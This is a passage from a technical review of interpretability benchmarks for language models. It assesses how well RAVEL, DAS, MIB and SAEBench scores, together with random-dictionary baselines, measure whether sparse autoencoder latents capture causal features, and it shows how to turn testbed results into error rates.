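Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the $m_i$ so that the model gives the labeled answer, and gradually lowers the temperature $T$. With $m_i=0.5$, a temperature of 10 takes about 51% of the latent's value from the source, and a temperature of 0.1 takes more than 99%. The mask therefore starts as a blend that gradients can easily adjust and ends as a list of latents to swap. The same method works on neurons, which in this literature means any single dimensions of an activation vector. Huang and colleagues used it only on neurons.

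### Learning a subspace instead

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, doesn't have to choose from existing units. It learns $k$ directions at right angles to each other, which form the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h'=h_b+W^\top W\,(h_s-h_b)$$

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (1, 1) and the source activation is (6, 1). The difference between source and base is (5, 0), and its component along the learned direction has length 3. The swap adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (2.8, 3.4). The result matches the source along the learned direction and the base at right angles to it. No choice of neurons to swap could do this, since swapping the first gives (6, 1) and swapping the second changes nothing.

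Training runs the swap, compares the model's answer with the answer expected from the labels, and adjusts $W$. Basic DAS trains only on the cause score. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions of both DAS and masks that also penalise changes to the other attributes. They tried between 32 and 2,048 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 worked best, so a DAS "feature" for a city's country can take up a large part of the space. The directions that Makelov and colleagues computed from labels also show what a linear feature could achieve, but they were found by averaging activations, while DAS trains directly on the model's answers.

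### The original Llama 2 results

Huang and colleagues report these combined scores, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What guides the choice of feature | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Attribute labels | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE latents | Attribute labels | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
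| Mask on neurons | Answers after swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | Answers after swaps | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Answers after swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Answers after swaps | 60.1% | 65.6% |

(The adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal leaves a classifier unable to read the attribute.)

The results table would have been more useful with a row for no intervention. Llama 2 answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so no intervention should give an isolation score of about 95% and a combined score of at least 47 or 48%. The SAE latents did about as well. Copying the whole vector scored lower than the 50% in the Paris example, probably because the last token of a name doesn't always hold everything the model uses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers.

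The per-attribute scores are more informative than the averages. These are for unseen cities.

| Method | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 70.0% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| Mask on neurons | 70.6% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 42.9% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 74.0% | 36.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

The SAE's combined scores for country and language are fairly close, at 55% and 48%, but swapping the country latents changed too much, while swapping the language latents changed almost nothing. Even multi-task DAS, the winning method, sometimes had almost no effect. For example, it scored 88.4% on isolation but 1.2% on cause for the past tense of unseen verbs.

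These results are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 100,000 sentences per entity type. They chose the latents with a classifier but trained the masks and DAS on swaps, so a low SAE score could reflect bad latents or a bad way of picking them. Masks and rotations add no reconstruction error, but the SAE swap replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and they point out that the resulting error counted as damage.

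### Four public SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the difference in selection by training the same kind of mask on every set of features. They compared neurons, DAS directions and the latents of four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs "end to end", with an extra penalty for changing the model's output, and trained the second with a further penalty for changing the activations of later layers.

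GPT-2 small answers correctly about few cities, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model got right. That left 40 cities and 1,600 pairs for each attribute. These are the results at layer 1.

| Features | Country swap: country changes | Country swap: continent stays | Continent swap: continent changes | Continent swap: country stays |
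|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 48% | 97% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 49% | 97% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 37% | 52% |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 84% | 24% | 24% | 81% |
| Apollo SAE, with later layers | 86% | 33% | 32% | 82% |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE only matches the neurons, that the other three SAEs do worse at every layer, and that none scores close to DAS. They add that an SAE whose latents spanned the DAS subspaces could match DAS's score, so the gap isn't inherent to SAEs.

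Matching the neurons may be an even weaker result than it sounds. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country but only 12% to change the continent, which is close to copying everything in one case and nothing in the other. Suppose that nearly half the pairs of cities share a continent, which is plausible for the 40 cities that GPT-2 small knows best. Copying the whole vector would then change the country almost every time and leave the continent correct nearly half the time. Doing nothing would keep the country almost every time and appear to change the continent nearly half the time. The neurons and the OpenAI SAE both have almost exactly these scores. Perhaps neither separates the two attributes at all, and a combined score of about 72% is what any method that fails to separate them would get on this dataset. The relevant comparison is the baseline with no intervention, which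 Chaudhary and Geiger plot. Dropping every pair that shares a continent would settle whether the neurons and the SAE separate the attributes.

Some of the SAEs made the model answer incorrectly before anyone swapped a latent, so the masks can't explain all the damage. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with its SAE reconstruction, GPT-2 small still answered 95% of the questions correctly with the OpenAI SAE but only about half with the Bloom SAE. With the second Apollo SAE, it correctly answered 1% of the country questions and none of the continent questions. The 1% figure is hard to reconcile with the table above, where swaps with the same SAE produced the right country 86% of the time. One of the two measurements may contain an error, or the swaps may have handled the reconstruction error differently.

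The results also depend on the layer. DAS does worse after layer 7, because by then the model has begun to move the information away from the city's token. After the last layer, every reconstruction leaves 100% of the answers correct, even though the Bloom SAE's error there is more than a thousand times its value at layer 1. That score doesn't measure reconstruction quality, because nothing after that point reads the city's token.

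### MIB's causal model

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), launched in 2025, turned RAVEL into a public competition with an explicit hypothesis about the mechanism. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tracks.

The circuit track scores a series of circuits of increasing size by their faithfulness. It mostly uses ordinary language models but also includes an InterpBench model for the Mary-and-John task, whose known circuit allows a direct check. The two kinds of score rank the methods differently. On the InterpBench model, where higher is better, attribution patching with mean ablation scores 0.78 and a variant of EAP-IG scores 0.71. On GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits stay much closer to the intact model, with an average distance of 0.03 against 0.29 for attribution patching. The comparison is imperfect because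 the models differ, but it is another reason not to equate faithfulness with recovering the mechanism.

MIB's causal-variable track is the relevant one for SAE latents. An entrant submits a location in the model and a featurizer, which is any map from activations to features and back. The featurizer can be an SAE, a rotation or simply the list of neurons. MIB then swaps the features said to carry one variable and checks whether the model's answer changes as a small causal model predicts. For RAVEL, this causal model looks up a city's country, continent and language as three separate variables, and the question determines which of them becomes the answer. MIB leaves out RAVEL's other attributes and entity types. It provides 100,000 examples for training, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and uses only models with at least 75% accuracy on a task.

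Every method is tested on the same fixed pairs of prompts, and the mix of questions in those pairs affects what a score means. If half the questions ask about the swapped attribute, a method that changes nothing and a method that copies everything each get about half the answers right, as in RAVEL's average. If the questions covered the three attributes equally often, changing nothing would give a score of about two thirds and copying everything about one third. A method that barely intervened would then look better than one that intervened too much, so a single accuracy figure needs a balanced set of prompts.

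In the benchmark's first results, DAS did best and SAE latents did no better than neurons. These results agree with the GPT-2 comparison and come from larger, newer models.

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, and it submitted two methods. Arad and colleagues report significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear projections, some of which used small neural networks to convert activations into features. The leaderboard stayed open afterwards.

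A non-linear featurizer can raise the score without revealing anything about the model. Suppose a small network learns to recognise Paris and Tokyo from their activations and stores a table of their continents. To give Paris the continent of Tokyo, it could output the activation of some other city that produces the desired answers. The swap would succeed, but the "continent" variable would exist only in the featurizer. A pure lookup table would fail on unseen cities, but a network that computes the continent itself could still pass. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations doesn't reward this behaviour, because the training never uses the labels.

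### When the answer key is wrong about the model

RAVEL's labels for the correct answers after a swap assume that the model stores the attributes separately, which it may not do. Suppose that a model looks up a city's country and then works out the continent and language from the country. Changing a perfect country feature from France to Japan would then also make the model place Paris in Asia and give its language as Japanese. RAVEL would count the changes in continent and language as errors. With only these three attributes, the feature would score 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, the same as copying the whole vector. The labels would be wrong for this model, even though the SAE, the matching rule and the swap had all worked.

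RAVEL's full set of city attributes includes five besides country. If the model derived continent, language and time zone from the country but stored latitude and longitude separately, a correct country feature could achieve an isolation score of at most 0.4.

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this, saying that some pairs of attributes may not be separable in a given model and that finding such a pair is informative about how the model organises its knowledge. In their results, country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model or the data rather than in any one method. They describe the unwanted changes as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

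This reply is reasonable if researchers treat the score as a measurement of the model. But RAVEL also ranks methods, and for that Huang and colleagues assume that more separation is better among methods that are faithful to the model. In a model that derives one attribute from another, a method that finds the true country feature will score lower than one that finds some direction affecting only the word "France".

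Comparing layers is one way to tell. If the model derives the continent from the country between layers 8 and 16, then changing the country at layer 8 should also change the continent, while changing it at layer 16 should be too late to do so. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues interpret this as attributes gradually separating, but derivation would produce the same pattern. The isolation score counts all wrong answers as the same failure, so it would help to record which one the model gives. Derivation should produce "Asia" specifically, while general damage could produce anything.

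Some entanglement comes from the way the questions are written. Huang and colleagues note that RAVEL's time zones are strings such as "Asia/Shanghai" and "Europe/Moscow", which usually begin with the continent. Swapping a correct continent feature could easily change the start of that string, which would lower the feature's RAVEL score. In one of their examples, swapping the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

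MIB's causal model explicitly assumes that attributes are separate variables. Stating this is an improvement because readers can see what a low score might refute, but the assumption could still be false. The best evidence for it is that DAS can change one attribute without changing the others, but this evidence depends on whether DAS has found something the model actually uses.

### A direction that works without being used

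DAS can find directions that change the answer in the right way even though the model never uses them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs from city to city but has no effect on later layers. The second does affect later layers, but it is 0 for every city. The base activation is (0, 0) and the source is (2, 0).

| What we swap | Result | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
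| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0, no change |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0, no change |
| The whole vector | (2, 0) | 0, no change |
| The direction halfway between the two | (1, 1) | 1, the answer changes |

Swapping activations along the diagonal direction takes the difference between the cities from the coordinate that doesn't affect later layers and adds part of it to the coordinate that does. DAS optimizes for a direction that produces the right answers, so it will find this one if nothing better is available. The model has a pathway from this site to the output but never uses it to transmit the city's identity.

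Huang and colleagues chose swaps partly to avoid artificial states of this kind, which is also the usual argument for resample ablation. Swapping a whole vector does avoid them, but swapping only a subspace combines parts of two runs and can produce a state like (1, 1), which no city in the example produces.

Held-out cities would not expose the fault either, because the diagonal direction works for any city. They do guard against memorisation, but only in the entity split. In the context split, a linear classifier predicted almost every attribute with close to 100% accuracy, including the pronunciation of verbs. Its accuracy on pronunciation fell to zero for unseen verbs, evidently because it had learned to recognise each verb. Multi-task DAS also scores higher on the context split, where every entity appears in the training data. Chaudhary and Geiger split their data by pairs, so their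 test pairs come from the same 40 cities as the training pairs. Their DAS scores of 94 to 96% show that suitable subspaces exist for those cities, but not that the subspaces would work for other cities.

Copying the whole vector gives some protection. In the example, this has no effect, which shows that the model doesn't use this location at all. In RAVEL, it usually does have an effect, so the model does use something there. DAS could still raise its score by mixing a real feature with diagonal directions, and training hundreds of directions gives it many ways to do so.

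A mask on SAE latents has much less freedom than DAS. It can only include or exclude directions that the SAE learned without seeing the answers, so it can't adjust a direction to make the swap work. Some of DAS's lead over SAEs may come from this extra freedom rather than from features that the SAEs missed. InterpBench's unaligned components could help measure how much. Any variable that DAS appears to find in one of them is a false alarm, and running the same test on SAE latents with a learned mask would give a false-alarm rate to compare with that of DAS.

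## SAEBench: which of its scores track the truth

RAVEL is also one of eight evaluations in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M.

| Evaluation | Intervention | What the score measures | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace the activation with its reconstruction | How well the model still predicts the next token | The text itself |
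| Automated interpretability | None | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires | The latent's own firing |
| Sparse probing | None | How well a classifier works with only 1, 2 or 5 latents | Human labels |
| Feature absorption | None | How much of a token's first-letter signal the expected latents miss | Spelling and trained probes |
| Unlearning | Force latents to negative values | Whether accuracy falls on biology questions but not on others | Multiple-choice answers |
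| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Set latents to zero | Whether a biased classifier loses its bias | Human labels |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set latents to zero | Whether one classifier gets worse while related ones don't | Human labels |
| RAVEL | Copy latents from another prompt | Whether one fact about an entity changes while others don't | Facts about the entity |

Most of these answer keys are labels or trained probes, and none describes a mechanism. The labels also cover few concepts, so the supervised scores reflect only a fraction of each SAE's latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

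### SCR, TPP and RAVEL step by step

SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, the researcher trains a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can succeed by reading profession, gender or both. The researcher then ranks the latents by how much they contribute to a separate gender classifier, sets the top $N$ to zero, and tests the biased classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

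$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{ablated}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{unbiased}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% right, and one trained without the bias gets 95%. If zeroing the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 80%, the score is 0.5.

TPP doesn't need a bias. The researcher trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions, and zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to class $i$. Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of classifier $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation for class $i$. Then

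$$\mathrm{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i-A_{i,i})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

If zeroing each class's latents costs its own classifier 25 percentage points and the others 5, the score is 0.20.

SCR and TPP both test whether latents are necessary and whether their effects are selective, but they measure those effects on a classifier that the researcher trained. The language model never runs on the ablated activation. This makes the tests fast, but a latent can be necessary for reading gender from an activation and still have no effect on the model's output. The scores are therefore better evidence about where an SAE represents information than about what causes the model's behaviour.

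RAVEL runs the model and checks its answers. SAEBench's version covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It chooses latents with a mask trained on 7,000 examples to change one attribute and preserve the others. For comparison, a combination of DAS and a mask scores 0.87.

SCR and TPP add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so any part of "gender" that the SAE missed stays in the activation and lowers the score. RAVEL leaves the error out because Karvonen and colleagues found that including it often lowered the combined score by about 0.02.

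An early reason to doubt TPP came from comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs for the normal model generally scored much higher on SAEBench's other metrics, but not on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that classifiers on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, which makes TPP hard to compare between models.

### Running the same test twice

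In May 2026, Chanin audited SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. Chanin co-wrote both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the audit checks one of Chanin's benchmarks against another. Chanin is unlikely to be hostile to SAEBench, but the audit depends on SynthSAEBench's definition of a good SAE. It leaves out feature absorption, a score Chanin helped to implement, on the grounds that it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring general quality.

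The first check runs each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation comes from the test. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by more than

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Chanin calculated these thresholds from a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

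| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined ("disentangle") | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

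On TPP with 50 latents, a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as the first for a single run to show that it was better. These thresholds are rough, because five runs give only a loose estimate of $s$, and $s$ varied by up to a factor of two across the four public SAEs that Chanin tested.

RAVEL's combined score is far more stable than either of its parts. Isolation had a standard deviation of 0.018, while the combined score had one of 0.001. If cause and isolation had varied independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must have moved in almost exactly opposite directions, probably because the mask intervened more strongly in some runs than in others, changing both the target fact and the facts it should have preserved. A researcher who reports only the cause score, the part closest to a sufficiency test, can't rely on the threshold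 of 0.004.

That threshold also applies only to comparisons between two finished SAEs. Comparing two designs requires allowing for differences between training runs, which can be much larger. In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 over three seeds for the combined RAVEL score of a single design.

Chanin measured this problem by training four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. In only 7 of 34 scores did the choice of variant account for more than a fifth of the variation. These were four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two settings of sparse probing on the 113 datasets, and RAVEL's combined score. On SCR and TPP with 10 latents, and on RAVEL's cause score, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. (Chanin points out that pure noise would do this about 38% of the time.)

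### Two scores that fall during training

For the second check, Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. A good measure of quality should rise as an SAE trains, and most of the scores did. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test ablated 10 or fewer latents, but fell for all four when it ablated 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting from 2 to 500 latents, and for both Matryoshka SAEs at 50 or more.

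Chanin regards a falling score as a clear warning sign because it implies that training makes an SAE worse. But training might really make SAEs worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues report that feature absorption increases with training time, and if a concept spreads over more latents, ablating a fixed number of them will remove less of it. This could explain why SCR falls, but it explains TPP poorly. Spreading a concept out should lower the score most when the test ablates only a few latents, and TPP rose at those settings.

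### Comparing the scores with true quality

The third check uses the 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on synthetic activations from SynthSAEBench, where the benchmark scores can be compared with the true features. The SAEs cover five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and each has 4,096 latents. MCC measures how closely their directions match those of the true features, and F1 measures how accurately they fire when those features are present.

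Chanin added three deliberately broken SAEs and one perfect one. The first broken SAE has random weights. The second also has random weights, but its thresholds are adjusted so that about 25 latents fire per sample. The third is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The perfect SAE, or oracle, has the first 4,096 planted features as its latents.

The tasks use planted features instead of human labels. Sparse probing tests for a single firing feature or a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". TPP uses groups of four sibling features from the hierarchy. SCR uses a target feature and a spurious one from different trees, and trains the biased classifier on samples that contain both features or neither. As negative controls, Chanin built more probing and TPP tasks from features outside the first 4,096, which the SAEs should lack the capacity to represent.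 The table gives rank correlations over the 35 trained SAEs.

| Test | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
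| TPP, negative control | 10 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| TPP, negative control | 500 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

With 10 latents, SCR tracks true quality about as well as sparse probing does on single features, but with 500, better SAEs get lower scores. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results for 20 latents, where Chanin still finds a positive correlation, so the reversal doesn't overturn their SCR results.

Even with 10 latents ablated, the oracle scores below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. This is probably partly because the test ablates a fixed number of latents. If the spurious label is one planted feature, the oracle has exactly one latent for it. The test still zeroes nine others, or 499 at the largest setting, and some of these may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the target over many latents might lose less. Repeating the test on the oracle while ablating only the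 correct latent would show how much of its low score comes from the extra ablations.

TPP with 10 latents doesn't track either measure of quality. Its correlation with MCC rises only to 0.18 when the comparison includes the broken SAEs and the oracle, which should make good and bad SAEs easier to tell apart. TPP also correlates more strongly with MCC on the negative controls than on the features the SAEs should have learned. The negative controls are imperfect, since a small SAE can blend a rare feature into a latent for something else. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to this mixing.

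Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1. This is a lenient standard for causal work, since an ablation depends on both a latent's direction and when it fires. Sparse probing with 16 latents counts as valid because it tracks MCC, even though its correlation with F1 is slightly negative. It also can barely distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones, because nearly all score above 0.99 on single features while their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

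SCR's result also depends on settings unrelated to the SAE. Raising the batch size used to train SCR's classifiers from 16 to 64 cut its correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54, in a comparison that included the broken SAEs and the oracle. Across variants of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin argues that this range is too wide to be sampling noise, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five items, even a rank correlation of 0.90 has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so the range is weak evidence of a real difference between variants.

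### Broken SAEs in a real model

RAVEL requires a language model that answers questions, so it could not be used in the synthetic check. But Chanin tested it on broken versions of a public Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents | RAVEL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
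| Random, same number of active latents | 0.744 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing doesn't detect the shuffled decoder because it depends only on when latents fire. SCR detects both broken SAEs. TPP seems to as well, but the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so its lead of about 0.04 is less secure than Chanin suggests.

RAVEL's large drop is harder to interpret. Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.29 means that the broken SAEs disrupted facts the model was supposed to preserve. Since RAVEL discards the reconstruction error, a shuffled decoder damages the activation before the mask swaps anything. The drop shows that RAVEL penalises a useless reconstruction, but not that it can distinguish a true country feature from a false one. SCR's control is easier to interpret because SCR adds the error back, so the activation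 is identical to the original when the test ablates nothing.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, but lists RAVEL's combined score among those to report by default because it has low noise and rises during training. Researchers know that this score is stable, but not whether it is valid.

### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested RAVEL and other scores on SAEs that training could improve only in limited ways. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, together with three kinds of baseline:

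- A frozen decoder keeps its directions at random values throughout training.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. These are the averages for BatchTopK over three seeds, with standard deviations for RAVEL.

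| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |

Soft-frozen SAEs also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores aren't enough to establish that features are meaningful. But their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score. The frozen decoder comes close to trained SAEs on sparse probing. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen decoder matches them, but the frozen decoder does only slightly better than no intervention.

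The RAVEL result therefore depends on how random a soft-frozen decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction in such a decoder has practically no chance of aligning with a given feature, which is true of near-perfect alignment, but partial alignment is easy. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The best of 73,728 purely random directions in this space would typically reach only about 0.09.

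When the constraint is tightened to a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent's cosine with a chosen feature can reach only about 0.31. Yet the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which is within one standard deviation of the fully trained score.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with JumpReLU SAEs, at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines on RAVEL in 20 of 30 comparisons. The ten exceptions include all six comparisons with soft-frozen decoders, and the other four come from one design at one layer. With three seeds per SAE, failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that two scores are equal.

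The two additional layers provide little evidence. Every SAE there, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and making no intervention scores about 0.5. The baselines therefore matched SAEs that had hardly edited anything. The evidence that nearly random dictionaries can do well on RAVEL comes almost entirely from layer 12.

Differences in reconstruction also affect the comparison. One frozen encoder, initialized from a different random distribution, explained only 11% of the variance and scored 0.40, worse than doing nothing. So the fully trained SAEs may outscore the frozen ones partly because they damage the activation less. Running RAVEL with the reconstruction error added back would help show how much of their lead comes from better features.

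A score is still informative even if a nearly random dictionary can match it. A combined score of 0.72 is well above 0.5, so some set of latents at layer 12 can change one fact more often than it disturbs the others. This is evidence that the model stores these facts at least partly separately at that layer, and that the dictionary's latents can together be used to edit them. But the score doesn't show that any latent in the set is a country feature, because a mask over 73,728 latents may be able to combine many poorly aligned directions into a successful edit. Limiting the mask to a few latents would test more directly whether any of them is a country feature.

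Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and comparing them on each score separately. At layer 12, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE beats the frozen decoder by 0.17 on RAVEL, so learning the directions seems to help, although better reconstruction may account for some of the gap. There is no gap between the fully trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder, which suggests that an SAE can score well without accurate directions.

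## Turning testbed results into error rates for a test

SAEBench compares whole dictionaries, but a researcher who has ablated one latent and seen a behaviour fail wants to know how often a latent that passes this test really causes the behaviour. A testbed can supply most of the answer.

### The procedure

The researcher first fixes every choice that could affect whether a feature passes: the matching rule, the replacement value, the treatment of the reconstruction error, the measure of behaviour and the passing score. Adjusting the passing score after seeing which reference features pass makes the test look more accurate than it is. If some tuning is unavoidable, the researcher should tune on one group of reference features and measure the error rates on another.

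The researcher then collects causal and idle reference features, and confirms which are which by intervening on the reference features instead of on latents. The causal group should include both features with backups and features that only work together, since single-latent tests treat the two differently. The idle group should include features that a test could mistake for causes, such as active features whose directions overlap with causal ones, because almost any test can reject a latent that never fires.

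Next, the researcher follows each causal feature through the pipeline and records any step where it is lost. Suppose a testbed has 50 causal features. The SAE misses 6, the matching rule chooses the wrong latents for 4 more, and 36 of the remaining 40 pass the test. The test's sensitivity, meaning the share of causal features that pass when the latents are right, is 36/40, or 90%. The whole pipeline finds 36/50, or 72%. A researcher who already has a good latent for the feature should use the 90% figure, while one who looked for a causal feature and found none should use the 72%.

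Suppose the same testbed has 160 idle features with well-matched latents, and 16 of them pass. The false positive rate is then 10%. With these sample sizes, the 95% intervals run from about 77% to 96% for sensitivity and from 6% to 16% for false positives. These intervals are too narrow if all the features come from one network, since a fault in that network or its SAE can affect many features at once. Resampling whole networks instead of single features gives intervals that better account for these shared faults.

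Finally, the researcher repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds and with each type of ablation, and reports the rates separately. Pooling them would hide large differences. In the InterpBench study by Geng and colleagues, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the share of misranked circuits from about 3% to 30%.

### From error rates to trust in a pass

In the invented testbed, 52 features passed and 36 of them were causal, so 69% of passes were right. That percentage doesn't carry over to another model, because it depends on how many of the tested features were causal to begin with. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $\varphi$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of tested features that are causal. The share of passes that are right is

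$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+\varphi(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the researcher applies the same test to 1,000 latents in an ordinary model, only 20 of which are causal.

| | Causal features | Of these, pass | Idle features | Of these, pass | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed | 40 | 36 | 160 | 16 | 69% |
| Ordinary model | 20 | 18 | 980 | 98 | 16% |

The test's error rates are the same in both rows, but the ordinary model has so many idle features that their false alarms swamp the real causes. A failed test, on the other hand, is very reliable here, since only 2 of the 884 latents that fail are causal. (This assumes that sensitivity is still 90%, which more redundancy in the ordinary model would undermine.)

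The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the passes to be right in the ordinary model. Showing that a rate is this low takes many idle features. Suppose a testbed has only 22, as many as Bal's toy network represented well, and none passes the test. If the true false positive rate were 13%, the chance of this result would be $0.87^{22}$, or about 5%, so a rate near 13% is still possible. Ruling out rates above 1.8% with the same confidence would take about 160 idle features with no false positives.

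The researcher doesn't know $\pi$ in an ordinary model, but can estimate it from the share $p$ of latents that pass:

$$\pi\approx\frac{p-\varphi}{s-\varphi}$$

In the example, 116 of 1,000 latents pass, so the estimate is (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 2%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If the testbed had given a rate of 6% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 7%, and at 12% it would be negative. The estimate is only useful when false positives are rare compared with true causes.

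### Matched controls and planted positives

An ordinary model's mechanisms are unknown, but controls can partly make up for this. Ablating random latents matched for firing rate and size shows how much damage an ablation of that kind does by itself. If the matched latents play no causal role, the share that pass the test estimates its false positive rate. Planted positives are interventions that should work, so the share that pass estimates the test's sensitivity. They can be directions computed to affect the output or behaviours trained into the model at a chosen place.

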